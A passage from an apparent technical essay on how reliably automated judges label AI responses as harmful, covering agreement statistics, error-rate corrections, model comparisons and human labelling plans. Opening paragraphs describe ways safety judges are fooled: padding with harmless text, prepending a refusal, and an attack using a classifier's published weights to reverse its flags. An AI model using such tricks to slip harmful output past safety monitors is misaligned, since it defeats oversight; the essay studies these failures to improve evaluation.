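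Deliberate changes have larger effects. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, missed all 50 unsafe ones, while the HarmBench classifier missed only six. In Gao's tests, adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response made the prompted models withdraw between 39% and 88% of their correct flags, but the HarmBench classifier withdrew only 0.4%. However, an attack that used the classifier's published weights to find a misleading string of text reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct flags.

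A judge can agree well with human labels and still be misled by a response's wording. *Safer or Luckier?* asked 11 older models which of two responses was safer, when the only difference was that one began with an apology. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the one with the apology, while Command R leaned the other way. Models that agreed better with people were not reliably harder to fool. The paper suggests that this is because a judge that looks only for apologies will agree well with human labels if most of the safe responses in the validation set contain one. The flaw would go unnoticed until the judge was given a harmful response that began with "I'm sorry".

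An added refusal can also mislead people, though less often. Two annotators checked 80 of the responses in Gao's study that had misled a judge. They disagreed on five, all of which turned out to be harmful. In two of those five, the added refusal had misled one annotator.

### When people disagree about the right label

The D/2 bound assumes that each response has one correct label, but reasonable definitions of harm sometimes give different labels. Schwinn and colleagues counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because the model had tried to comply. A judge that requires real help would label the same response harmless. When two judges disagree on such responses, at least one is wrong under either definition, but which one may depend on the definition. The bound still holds once the tester has chosen a definition.

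The method is harder to apply when people who share a definition still disagree. MT-Bench's human experts agree on about 80% of comparisons. If every comparison has a correct answer, at least one expert in a typical pair is wrong on 10% or more of them. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report how accurate those experts could have been. Whether a correct answer exists depends on the subject, and the method can't show it.

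In practice, researchers construct the reference labels themselves. For the psychosis study, two raters separately answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. They had already refined the questions that produced poor agreement in a trial round. They then discussed each remaining disagreement and chose a label together. This is a sensible procedure, but in the final dataset, the labels they settled by discussion appear as certain as the ones they independently agreed on.

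Majority votes hide uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call a response harmful. A randomly chosen panel of three will still vote "harmless" about 35% of the time, and a judge that flags the response will then be marked wrong because of who happened to be on the panel. Both the HarmBench labels that Gao used and the labels behind *Know Thy Judge* are majority votes of three people.

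Li and colleagues treat the split in human opinion as the correct answer. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, 60% of an ideal panel of judges would too, and a unanimous panel would be wrong whichever label it chose. By this measure, the 32 judges came about as close to the human split on toxicity as one or two randomly chosen people would.

This suits responses like the financial advice that one judge mostly rejected and the others mostly accepted in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. It doesn't suit disputes that reflect a difference in knowledge. If most readers miss a dangerous step in chemical instructions and one chemist notices it, the chemist is right.

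## When can a reported rate be trusted although single labels cannot?

A tester can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests even if some labels are wrong. Each case of compliance that the judge misses lowers the reported rate, and each false flag raises it, so the rate is correct when the two kinds of mistake are equal in number. Many safety claims concern only a rate, such as the claim that a model complies less often than its predecessor. Wrong labels matter more when a developer wants to block or fix particular responses.

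### Mistakes that cancel

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, sent three models harmful requests based on life in Nigeria, such as how to run a local fraud scheme. They wrote each request in English and Hausa and set it in the past, the present, the future or a mix of these. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 64.8% of the 1,440 responses. Two experts checked 270 of the responses and found that the judge had missed 26 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. Those 36 errors made 13.3% of the labels wrong, but the misses outnumbered the false flags by only 16, so the judge's rate for the sample was 5.9 points too low.

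The published precision of 94.4% implies roughly this table:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| **Judge passes** | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| **Total** | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The judge missed 13% of the unsafe responses and flagged 13% of the safe ones. (The paper gives 9.6% and 3.7% because it divides both counts by all 270 responses.) The mistakes didn't cancel, even with equal error rates, because there were two and a half times as many unsafe responses as safe ones.

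For any judge there is one true rate at which its mistakes cancel on average:

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity))

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates true rates below this point and understates those above it. For the judge in the Nigerian study, the point is about 50%. Said and Sani call their rates conservative lower bounds, which seems right for the overall 64.8% but may be wrong for the safest results. For example, the judge flagged 23.3% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses to Hausa requests about the future. If its error rates were the same there, the true rate would be about 14%.

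A judge with fewer wrong labels can have just as large an error in its rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels on 200 responses and found only 14 mistakes (7%), but 13 of them were misses. The judge's rate was therefore 6 points too low, about the same error as in the Nigerian study.

Running the judge on more responses doesn't correct its reported rate, because it keeps making both kinds of mistake at the same rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly recognized 90% of one class of responses and 70% of the other, with 1,000 responses per test. The usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was near the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

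### Correcting for known error rates

If testers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from its reported rate to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judges E and F show how it works. On responses with a true rate of 5%, E reported 6.4% and F reported 12.5%:

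| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.044 / 0.88 | 5% |
| F | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.025 / 0.50 | 5% |

Judge F flags 60% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. It would therefore flag 10% of responses even if none were harmful, which is 2.5 points below the 12.5% it reports. Each percentage point of harmful responses raises the share it flags by half a point, so a true rate of 5% accounts for the difference. The two judges' corrected rates match, although they still disagree about many individual responses.

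Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the other numbers, so if F's reported rate is off by one percentage point, its corrected rate is off by two.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses to estimate the error rates, and each judge labels another 1,000. If the true rate is 5%, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points for judge E and ±10 points for judge F. The correction has removed F's bias, but F's interval still runs from zero to about 15%. The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of ±3 points.

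A tester who can afford human labels may not need this correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can label unlimited responses for free. By their condition, if the true rate is 5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96% on both. They also compared seven judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough there, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

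When harm is rare, specificity needs the most careful measurement. At a true rate of 5%, an error in specificity shifts the corrected rate 19 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 19 harmless responses for every harmful one. A validation set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses would widen judge E's interval slightly, to ±3.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how many more responses of each kind to label.

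#### Error rates from the wrong responses

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the validation set. The MLCommons judge's error rates on human-labelled responses, for example, can't have held in its test, because putting them into the formula with the reported rate of 11.08% gives a true rate of −59%.

A tester can at least tell that an impossible answer is wrong, but a small mismatch can give a wrong answer that looks reasonable. If judge E's specificity were 0.96 in the test instead of 0.98, it would report 8.3%, and the formula would convert that to 7.2%, when the true rate is 5%. Such mismatches are likely in practice because judges' error rates change with the style of the responses.

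Too few labels can also produce negative corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

The formula can't correct the reported rate if a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge raised no flags but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the reported rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

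The correction works better when testers have measured the error rates well on similar material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to count how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its false matches and missed matches cancel when the true rate is about 20%. The raw rate for pairs of AI reviewers was around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a point. For pairs that included a human, the raw rates were 5% to 8%. The formula turns a raw rate of 5% into about 2%, so more than half of the matches counted at that rate would be false.

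### Adding the average human-minus-judge gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels the full set of responses, and people label a random sample of it. The tester then calculates how much higher or lower the human rate is than the judge's rate on the sample, and adds that gap to the judge's rate on the full set:

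estimated rate = judge's rate on the full set + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

In the Nigerian study, adding the 5.9-point gap to the judge's rate of 64.8% gives an estimate of 71%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 70%. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so "true rate" here means the rate these experts would have reported. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69.

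Wrong labels that cancel don't bias a PPI estimate, but they make it less certain. The variance of the average gap is the share of sampled responses on which the judge and the people differ, minus the square of the average gap, all divided by the sample size. For the Nigerian sample, this gives about ±4 points, while the 270 human labels alone would give about ±5. If the judge had made 16 misses and no false flags, the average gap would have been the same, but the uncertainty would have been just under ±3 points.

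A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight if its labels predict the human ones poorly. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. With 200 random human labels, 1,000 further responses labelled only by the judge, and a true rate of 5%, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Method | Judge E | Judge F |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
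| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.0 points | ±9.6 points |
| PPI | ±2.6 points | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 points | ±2.9 points |

With judge F, both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ gains a little from F and considerably more from E.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is better still. They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The correction could use the human votes for only 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals had an average width of 27 to 30 points for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals covered more than three quarters of the possible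 range and were too wide to be useful.

Even in the PPI++ result, the judges seem to have added nothing useful. The 10% sample contained 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

#### Which sample does each method need?

PPI needs human labels for a random sample of the test. Lee and colleagues simulated a test in which 50% of answers were correct, but the human-labelled set had anywhere from 25% to 75% correct. PPI was biased whenever this share differed from the test's 50%, while Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate because the judge's error rates were the same in both sets. A tester who deliberately adds harmful responses to a validation set can therefore still use Rogan–Gladen, but not the simple PPI formula.

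If testers choose the sample by the judge's labels, they have to weight each group's results by its share of the full set of responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sampled 100 responses that its judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed. People labelled 99 of the first group and 13 of the second as unsafe. If the judge had flagged 10% of the full set, the estimated true rate would be 10% × 0.99 + 90% × 0.13, or about 22%. In the unweighted sample, people labelled 56% of responses unsafe and the judge flagged 50%. Adding that 6-point gap to the judge's 10% would give an estimate of only 16%.

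#### Testing a safety limit

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the true rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the rate a judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then lower that figure to allow for uncertainty. The model passes if the judge reports less than this threshold. Suppose the limit is 10% and people have labelled 200 responses as before. Judge E's threshold is about 8%, so the model passes with a reported rate of 6.4%. Judge F's threshold is about 10.5%, so the same model fails with a reported rate of 12.5%, although its true rate hasn't changed.

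Feng and colleagues tried the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, and two Llama models judged them. With a reliable judge, their test was better at recognizing a safe model than a test that used only the human labels, and PPI usually did better still. Neither did as well as an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates, so uncertainty about those rates reduces part of the benefit of a good judge.

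In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of that loss by estimating the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. On SafeRLHF, this cut the average squared error by around 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. When human labels were scarce, making separate estimates for responses grouped by the judge's confidence cut the error by more than 30%. The restriction introduces a small bias, so the method is most attractive when a tester has few labels.

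### Multiplying by precision

Some jailbreak studies use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. If 80% of a judge's flags are correct, a reported rate of 10% becomes 8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates this way because people labelled only the responses its first judge had flagged.

Multiplying a judge's flag rate by its precision removes the false flags but does not add the harmful responses the judge missed. Judge F, for example, flags 125 of 1,000 responses, of which 30 are harmful, so its precision is 24%. Multiplying 12.5% by 0.24 gives 3%, but the true rate is 5% because F missed another 20 harmful responses.

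In the Nigerian sample, correcting for precision makes the rate less accurate. The judge flagged 65.6% of the 270 responses, and the experts called 71.5% unsafe. Multiplying the judge's rate by its precision of 94.4% lowers it to 61.9%. The correction removes only the judge's false flags, which had partly offset its misses.

Dividing the result by the sensitivity would complete the correction:

true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

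For judge F, dividing the precision-corrected rate of 3% by the sensitivity of 0.60 gives 5%. But measuring sensitivity requires people to check the responses the judge passed for harm, an expense testers hoped to avoid. Without that measurement, the precision-corrected rate is only a minimum, which can be enough to show that an attack works but not that a model is safe.

When a test makes many attempts at each request, one false flag can count as a success, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. If 22% of flags were correct and the mistakes were independent, at least one of five flags would be correct 71% of the time. The real figure could be lower, since a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may also misclassify similar ones.

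### Comparing two models

A judge with the same error rates for two models shrinks the gap between them but keeps them in the right order, apart from sampling noise. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by J. If two models have true rates of 5% and 15%, judge F reports 12.5% and 17.5%. The 10-point gap becomes 5 points, and the second model appears to comply 1.4 times as often as the first instead of three times as often.

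A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates depend on how each model writes. Suppose model X complies with 5% of harmful requests and model Y with 8%. X explains its refusals at length and repeats details of the request, so the judge wrongly flags 8% of its harmless responses, compared with 2% of Y's. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from both, it reports a rate of 12.1% for X and 9.0% for Y.

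Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in a test of accuracy rather than safety. Judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The estimated gaps were:

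| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw rates put the models in the wrong order, and correcting both with one set of error rates made the mistake far larger. PPI++ got the order right but overstated the gap, and its interval didn't include the true value. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the judge showed no clear sign of treating them differently. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and making weaker claims if the values are low or differ.

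In safety tests, a judge may treat a model from its own family differently. Said and Sani had GPT-4o label 150 of the responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged. Both judges called 40% of Claude's responses safe, but the Gemini judge called 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o called 18% safe. Said and Sani interpret this as a bias towards the judge's own family. The evidence is thin. The percentages suggest 50 responses per model, so the 8-point difference would be four responses, and GPT-4o may have been the judge that was wrong.

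*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used human labels to check whether the judge favoured models from its own company. The judge's rate was about 4 points too low both for Claude, which came from that company, and for the other models. This is better evidence of equal treatment than a comparison with a second judge, although the result differed within one catalogue, which had only 14 items available.

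Correcting each rate can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, using human votes for 10% of the comparisons to correct the judge. Over 100 random splits of the data, they counted how often each method recovered the full ranking:

| Judge | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
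| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with human votes for 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw rates already ranked the models well, and correcting them with error rates estimated from few votes added more noise than it removed. With more votes, the correction helped. If the true differences are very large, as in the retrieval study, neither the choice of judge nor the correction is likely to change the order.

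### When a majority vote helps

Testers often hope to avoid these corrections by using several judges and taking the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges had F's error rates and made mistakes independently, the majority would flag only 2.8% of harmless responses, because at least two judges would have to be wrong about the same response. At a true rate of 5%, the panel would report 5.9%, compared with 12.5% from one judge. But if the judges all made the same mistakes, the panel would report 12.5% however many judges it had.

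Taking a majority vote doesn't always improve accuracy, even when the judges make independent mistakes. If each judge catches only 40% of some subtle kind of harm, a majority of three catches 35%, because voting favors the verdict each judge is more likely to give, which in this case is wrong.

The evidence for combining verdicts is mixed. On toxic online comments, Feng and colleagues found that combining several prompts gave a judge higher sensitivity and fewer false flags than either of two single prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear relationship between the average score of several safety judges and how harmful people had rated Llama-3.1-8B's responses. Those responses came from attacks and had already misled or convinced one judge, so they are a harder test than ordinary comments.

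A tester can check whether voting helped by treating the panel as a single judge and comparing its verdicts with human labels. PPI works the same way for a panel as for a single judge, because it uses only the final label and doesn't require the members' mistakes to be independent.

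## What agreement evidence should a safety claim carry?

A corrected rate can support the claim that a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, but it says nothing about any particular response. What a developer or tester needs to publish therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Main evidence | Is response-by-response agreement between judges essential? |
|---|---|---|
| This response is safe | A person's reading, or the measured share of such passes that are harmful | Yes, to decide which responses a person reads |
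| The test covers this kind of harm | The share of known harmful responses of this kind that the judge catches | Yes, within the category |
| The harmful-compliance rate is 5% | Human labels on a random or weighted sample | No, a corrected rate is enough |
| Model X is safer than model Y | One judge, one set of requests and human labels for both models | No, but a second judge is a useful check |
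| This harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000 | A person's reading of every flag, and the judge's measured sensitivity | No, but people must check individual responses |

### One response is safe

Disagreement between two judges about a response is a good reason for a person to read it, but a pass from both is a much weaker reason to skip it.

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, work through this problem with a demonstration in which language models assess a patient's risks before surgery. One model plays the anaesthetist and summarises the risks, while others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own summaries. A judge then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a concordance score out of 100, and the case goes to a human if the score is low.

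The score is a weighted average of coverage of the specialist's risks (30%), critical items (30%), correctness (20%), the order of priorities (10%) and the recommended actions (10%). If the anaesthetist's summary omits one critical item, the critical-items part can't exceed 0.4. With full marks on everything else, the total could still reach 82, which counts as medium concordance. A second rule therefore caps the total at 69 in such cases and requires human review.

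Neither rule helps if both models overlook the same thing. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make high oxygen levels under anaesthetic dangerous years after treatment. If the anaesthetist's summary and the specialist's both omit it, they agree and nobody is alerted. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but its argument about design applies to any pair of safety judges.

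Clegg and colleagues also distrust scores that depend on a model's own interpretation of a phrase such as "factually supported", even if the model applies that interpretation consistently. They want explicit rules, traceable evidence and calculations that ordinary software carries out.

A developer who wants to release responses without human review needs to know how many of the responses that both judges pass are harmful. The only way to estimate this is to have people label a sample of those responses.

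### A kind of harm is covered

If a judge flags nothing in a category, the model may be safe there, or the judge may be unable to recognize that kind of harm, as ShieldGemma seemed to be with fraud in the retrieval study. Comparing ShieldGemma with LlamaGuard revealed the gap, but two judges with the same gap in their policies would agree perfectly.

A better test is to give the judge responses that people have already identified as harmful. If it catches all 20 known fraud responses in a set, its sensitivity to similar responses is probably at least 83%. If the set has only ten and it catches them all, that lower limit drops to 69%.

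Adding a category to the judge's instructions may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information in their instructions but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe. A tester who uses an unusual definition should therefore include responses whose correct label changes under it.

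Both low and high scores in a category need checking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a score of 0.868 for hateful content, where 1 is best. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which its policies permit. Checking only disappointing scores can correct false alarms like these, but it leaves violations the judge missed undetected. Three of the four extremism scores in the same table are 1.000, but a judge that couldn't recognize extremism would also give that score.

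### A rate has a given value

This claim doesn't require two judges to flag the same responses. Judges E and F disagreed about many responses, but each gave the right rate after correction. The tester needs one judge's labels on the full test and human labels on a random or properly weighted sample of it.

The claim also has to include a description of what the human labellers counted as harmful, because a correction converts a judge's rate into the rate those labellers would have given. Judges can use very different definitions of harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges, two of which copied the methods behind the public leaderboards JailbreakBench and AILuminate, and reported a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23 for the panel. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.03, between StrongReject and a judge built on Claude, to 0.67, between the SorryBench and AILuminate judges. A reader who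 has a different judge in mind can therefore learn little from an uncorrected rate from one of these judges.

A majority vote doesn't remove the need for human labels. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety to fine-tuned models, bases its main results on a majority vote of three judges. On about 280,000 responses, the judges were unanimous only 22% of the time, and pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 53%. If three judges chose between two labels by tossing coins, they would be unanimous 25% of the time, and each pair would agree 50% of the time. Some of the tasks may have offered more than two labels, which would lower the agreement expected by chance. Even so, a majority verdict from judges who agree this little is weak evidence of a model's true rate.

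Readers also need to know which requests the rate describes. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 system card that it chose difficult requests for its main safety benchmarks, so the error rates don't represent average use. The margin of error also depends on which questions the claim covers. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A claim about the larger population needs a wider interval, because a different sample of questions could have given a different result.

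### One model is safer than another

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A claim like this requires the same judge, with the same instructions, for both models. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent includes a comparison where the judge changed. For a test of expert knowledge in several languages, OpenAI used a stricter automated grader than it had used for an earlier model, deep research. It estimated that this change alone would lower deep research's scores by around 3%, but did not adjust the published scores. Because OpenAI disclosed the change, readers can allow for it.

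In a safety test, a change of that size could be larger than the failure rate itself. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. That means Mythos Preview failed about 2.2% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 0.8%, a nearly threefold difference. But a judge could produce the whole difference by wrongly flagging an extra 1.4% of Mythos Preview's responses. People could check this with little effort by reading every flagged response from both models and a random sample of passes from each.

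Testers who know the judge's error rates for each model don't need a second judge. When those rates are unknown, a second judge that ranks the models the same way provides some reassurance, though the same feature of one model's style may mislead both judges.

Two methods can give a model similar safety scores while disagreeing about individual responses. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, compares the share of runs in which an agent made an unsafe tool call with the share that language-model judges called successful attacks. The two rates were close for most models, but the tool-call check agreed with each judge only about 81% to 85% of the time. That may be enough agreement to rank models that differ widely, but not to decide which runs a developer should fix.

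### A harm is rarer than some limit

False alarms are easier to handle than harm the judge missed, because when flags are few, people can read all of them and discard the wrong ones.

If a perfect judge finds no harmful responses in a sample of 3,000, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of responses.) If the judge catches only 60% of harmful responses, the same claim requires 5,000 responses with none flagged. The claim therefore depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. At a true rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 responses contains about four harmful ones, and a judge that caught all four could still have a sensitivity of only 40%.

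Testers therefore have to collect harmful responses, for example from older models or successful attacks. If the judge catches 90 of 100 harmful responses, its sensitivity is probably at least 82%, and about 3,600 responses without a confirmed harm would support the 0.1% limit. This works only if the collected responses resemble those the tested model would produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* criticizes the usual practice of validating judges on fixed test sets and then using them on adversarial attacks, where they do much worse.

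A correction to the alignment testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a judge that flags nothing, and agreement with a second judge that also flags nothing adds no evidence of reliability.

### A minimum report

These claims need different evidence, but a short standard report would let readers check most of them. For judges A and B, it would contain:

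| Item | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both, only A, only B, neither | 60, 40, 40, 860 | |
| Reported rates | 10% each | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| Positive agreement | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Negative agreement | 0.956 | 0.945 to 0.964 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Results by category | The same four counts for each kind of harm | |
| Repeat-run agreement | Positive agreement between two runs of each judge | |
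| Human labels | Results for each of the four groups, and agreement between labellers | |

The report should also state the definition of harm and each judge's version, instructions and settings.

The four counts matter most because readers can calculate the agreement statistics from them. Testers should still publish the statistics, since few readers will do the arithmetic. Kappa is useful mainly when flags are common.

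A tester can calculate the interval for positive agreement from the Jaccard coefficient, which here is 60 of 140, or 43%. The usual interval for that percentage is 35% to 51%, which converts to 0.52 to 0.68 for positive agreement. This method assumes that the responses are independent. Ten jailbreak versions of one request are not independent, so a tester who uses them should resample whole requests to get the interval.

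Repeat runs can reveal that a judge's individual verdicts change even when its total stays the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly notes that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Only the first agent's failures can be targeted. The researchers ran each task five times to tell such agents apart. For a judge, two runs on the same saved responses are a reasonable minimum. Generating new responses for each run would mix the judge's inconsistency with the tested model's.

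The human labellers should work separately at first, and the report should include how often they agreed. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, had three people and two language-model judges rate the severity of harm from 1 to 5 in 80 samples. The judges' ratings of the models' reasoning exactly matched a person's 84.7% of the time, while two people's ratings matched 80.9% of the time. This comparison shows how much agreement the task allows. But the sample was balanced across kinds of failure, so the 84.7% figure doesn't show how many flags would be correct in a test where harm is rare.

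### A labelling plan for 1,000 responses

The four groups also show where human labels are most useful. Suppose people label all 140 responses that at least one judge flagged and a random 100 of the 860 that neither did. Each response in that last sample represents 8.6 responses. The counts of harmful responses below are invented, with those for the disputed groups taken from the earlier example:

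| Group | Responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 60 | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Only A flags | 40 | 40 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Only B flags | 40 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 860 | 100 | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 96 | | 111.2 |

The estimated true rate is 11.1%. Without the weights, it would be 96 of 240, or 40%. Judge A correctly flagged 84 responses and judge B 64, so the estimates for each judge are:

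| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 58% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96% |

Both judges flagged 10% of the responses, close to the estimated true rate, but A is clearly better. People read every response A flagged, so if their labels are right, its precision on these 1,000 responses is known exactly.

The other estimates depend heavily on the two harmful responses in the last group. Finding two in a sample of 100 is consistent with about 3 to 58 among the 860. The true rate could therefore be between 9.7% and 15.2%, and A's sensitivity between 55% and 87%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful responses, the 860 could still have included up to about 23.

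One labelling mistake in this group changes the estimated rate by almost a percentage point. It makes sense to have a second person label the whole sample of 100, not just the two harmful responses, since the first person could also have missed a harmful response among the other 98.

The plan is more efficient than labelling 240 responses at random. By the usual approximation, its margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±3.5 for the random sample. The random sample would also include only about 14 of the 60 shared flags and 19 of the 80 disputed responses. Any extra labels should go to the group that neither judge flagged. Labelling 300 of those responses instead of 100 would halve the margin to about ±1.1 points.

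The results also show how likely a single response is to be harmful after it has been judged safe. About 3% of the responses that A passed are harmful, compared with 2% of those that both judges passed. The second judge reduces the risk, but by less than many people would expect from two independent checks.

Estimating the shared misses from the overlap between the judges, instead of sampling the last group, will usually give too low a number, because judges often miss the same kinds of harmful response. Ecologists use the overlap method to estimate an animal population by trapping twice. Judge A caught 54 of the 64 harmful responses that B flagged, or 84%. If A caught the same share of all harmful responses, there would be about 100, of which both judges missed about six. The sample gives an estimate of 17, though it is too uncertain to rule out six.

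#### When only 2% of responses are flagged

Suppose each judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses and their positive agreement is still 0.60. They share 12 flags, disagree on 16 responses, and both pass 972. A random sample of 100 would contain about one shared flag and one or two disputed responses, far too few to evaluate either judge. Labelling all 28 responses flagged by at least one judge avoids that problem and takes little work.

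Even with all 28, the interval for positive agreement is 0.42 to 0.76. The tester would need about 5,000 responses to get an interval as narrow as the one at a 10% rate.

The responses that neither judge flagged are now a bigger problem. If 1% of these 972 responses are harmful, that is about ten, perhaps half as many as the judges found. But a random sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. A tester can improve the odds by dividing the unflagged responses further, for example into plain refusals and everything else. The tester then has people label a larger share of the second group and weights each group separately. The sample should still include a few refusals, because a response can begin by refusing and then comply.

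### Costs and the case against measuring agreement

Having three people label the 240 responses would cost $660 at the wage and pace assumed earlier, compared with $2,750 for all 1,000. Experts in chemistry or biology would cost much more. The second judge and the repeat runs add computing costs, while publishing the four counts costs nothing.

There may be too few flags in each category of harm to calculate a meaningful kappa. Sixty shared flags across eleven categories, for instance, average only five or six each. The raw counts for each category are still worth publishing because they can show, for example, that a judge never flags fraud.

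Publishing can also create risks. A developer may be right to withhold dangerous responses, but it can still release the labels and response numbers. If the same judge filters a product, details of what it misses could help attackers, so the developer could give the category results to an outside auditor instead.

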